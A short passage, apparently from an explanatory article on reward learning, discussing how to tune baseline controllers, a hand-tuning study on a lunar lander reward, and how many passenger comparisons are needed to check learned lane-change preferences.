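The baseline controller also needs proper tuning, because beating a carelessly tuned one is weak evidence that a learned reward is good. In the same study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners set the lander's reward weights by hand. Those who saw the coefficient after each change produced rewards with a 63% landing rate, compared with 20% for those who saw only the total reward of each clip.

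A final comparison catches large errors quickly. Given a choice between the 1.5-second lane change and a hand-tuned 4.5-second one, our passenger rejects the 1.5-second ride more than 99% of the time. But they would pick their favourite 3.5-second ride over the 4.5-second one only 58% of the time, so it would take about 150 comparisons to show that this preference is real, ten times as many as the program needed to learn the weights. The designer can divide those comparisons among many passengers, and should use each passenger's few test rides to cover varied traffic, where a serious error is most likely to show.
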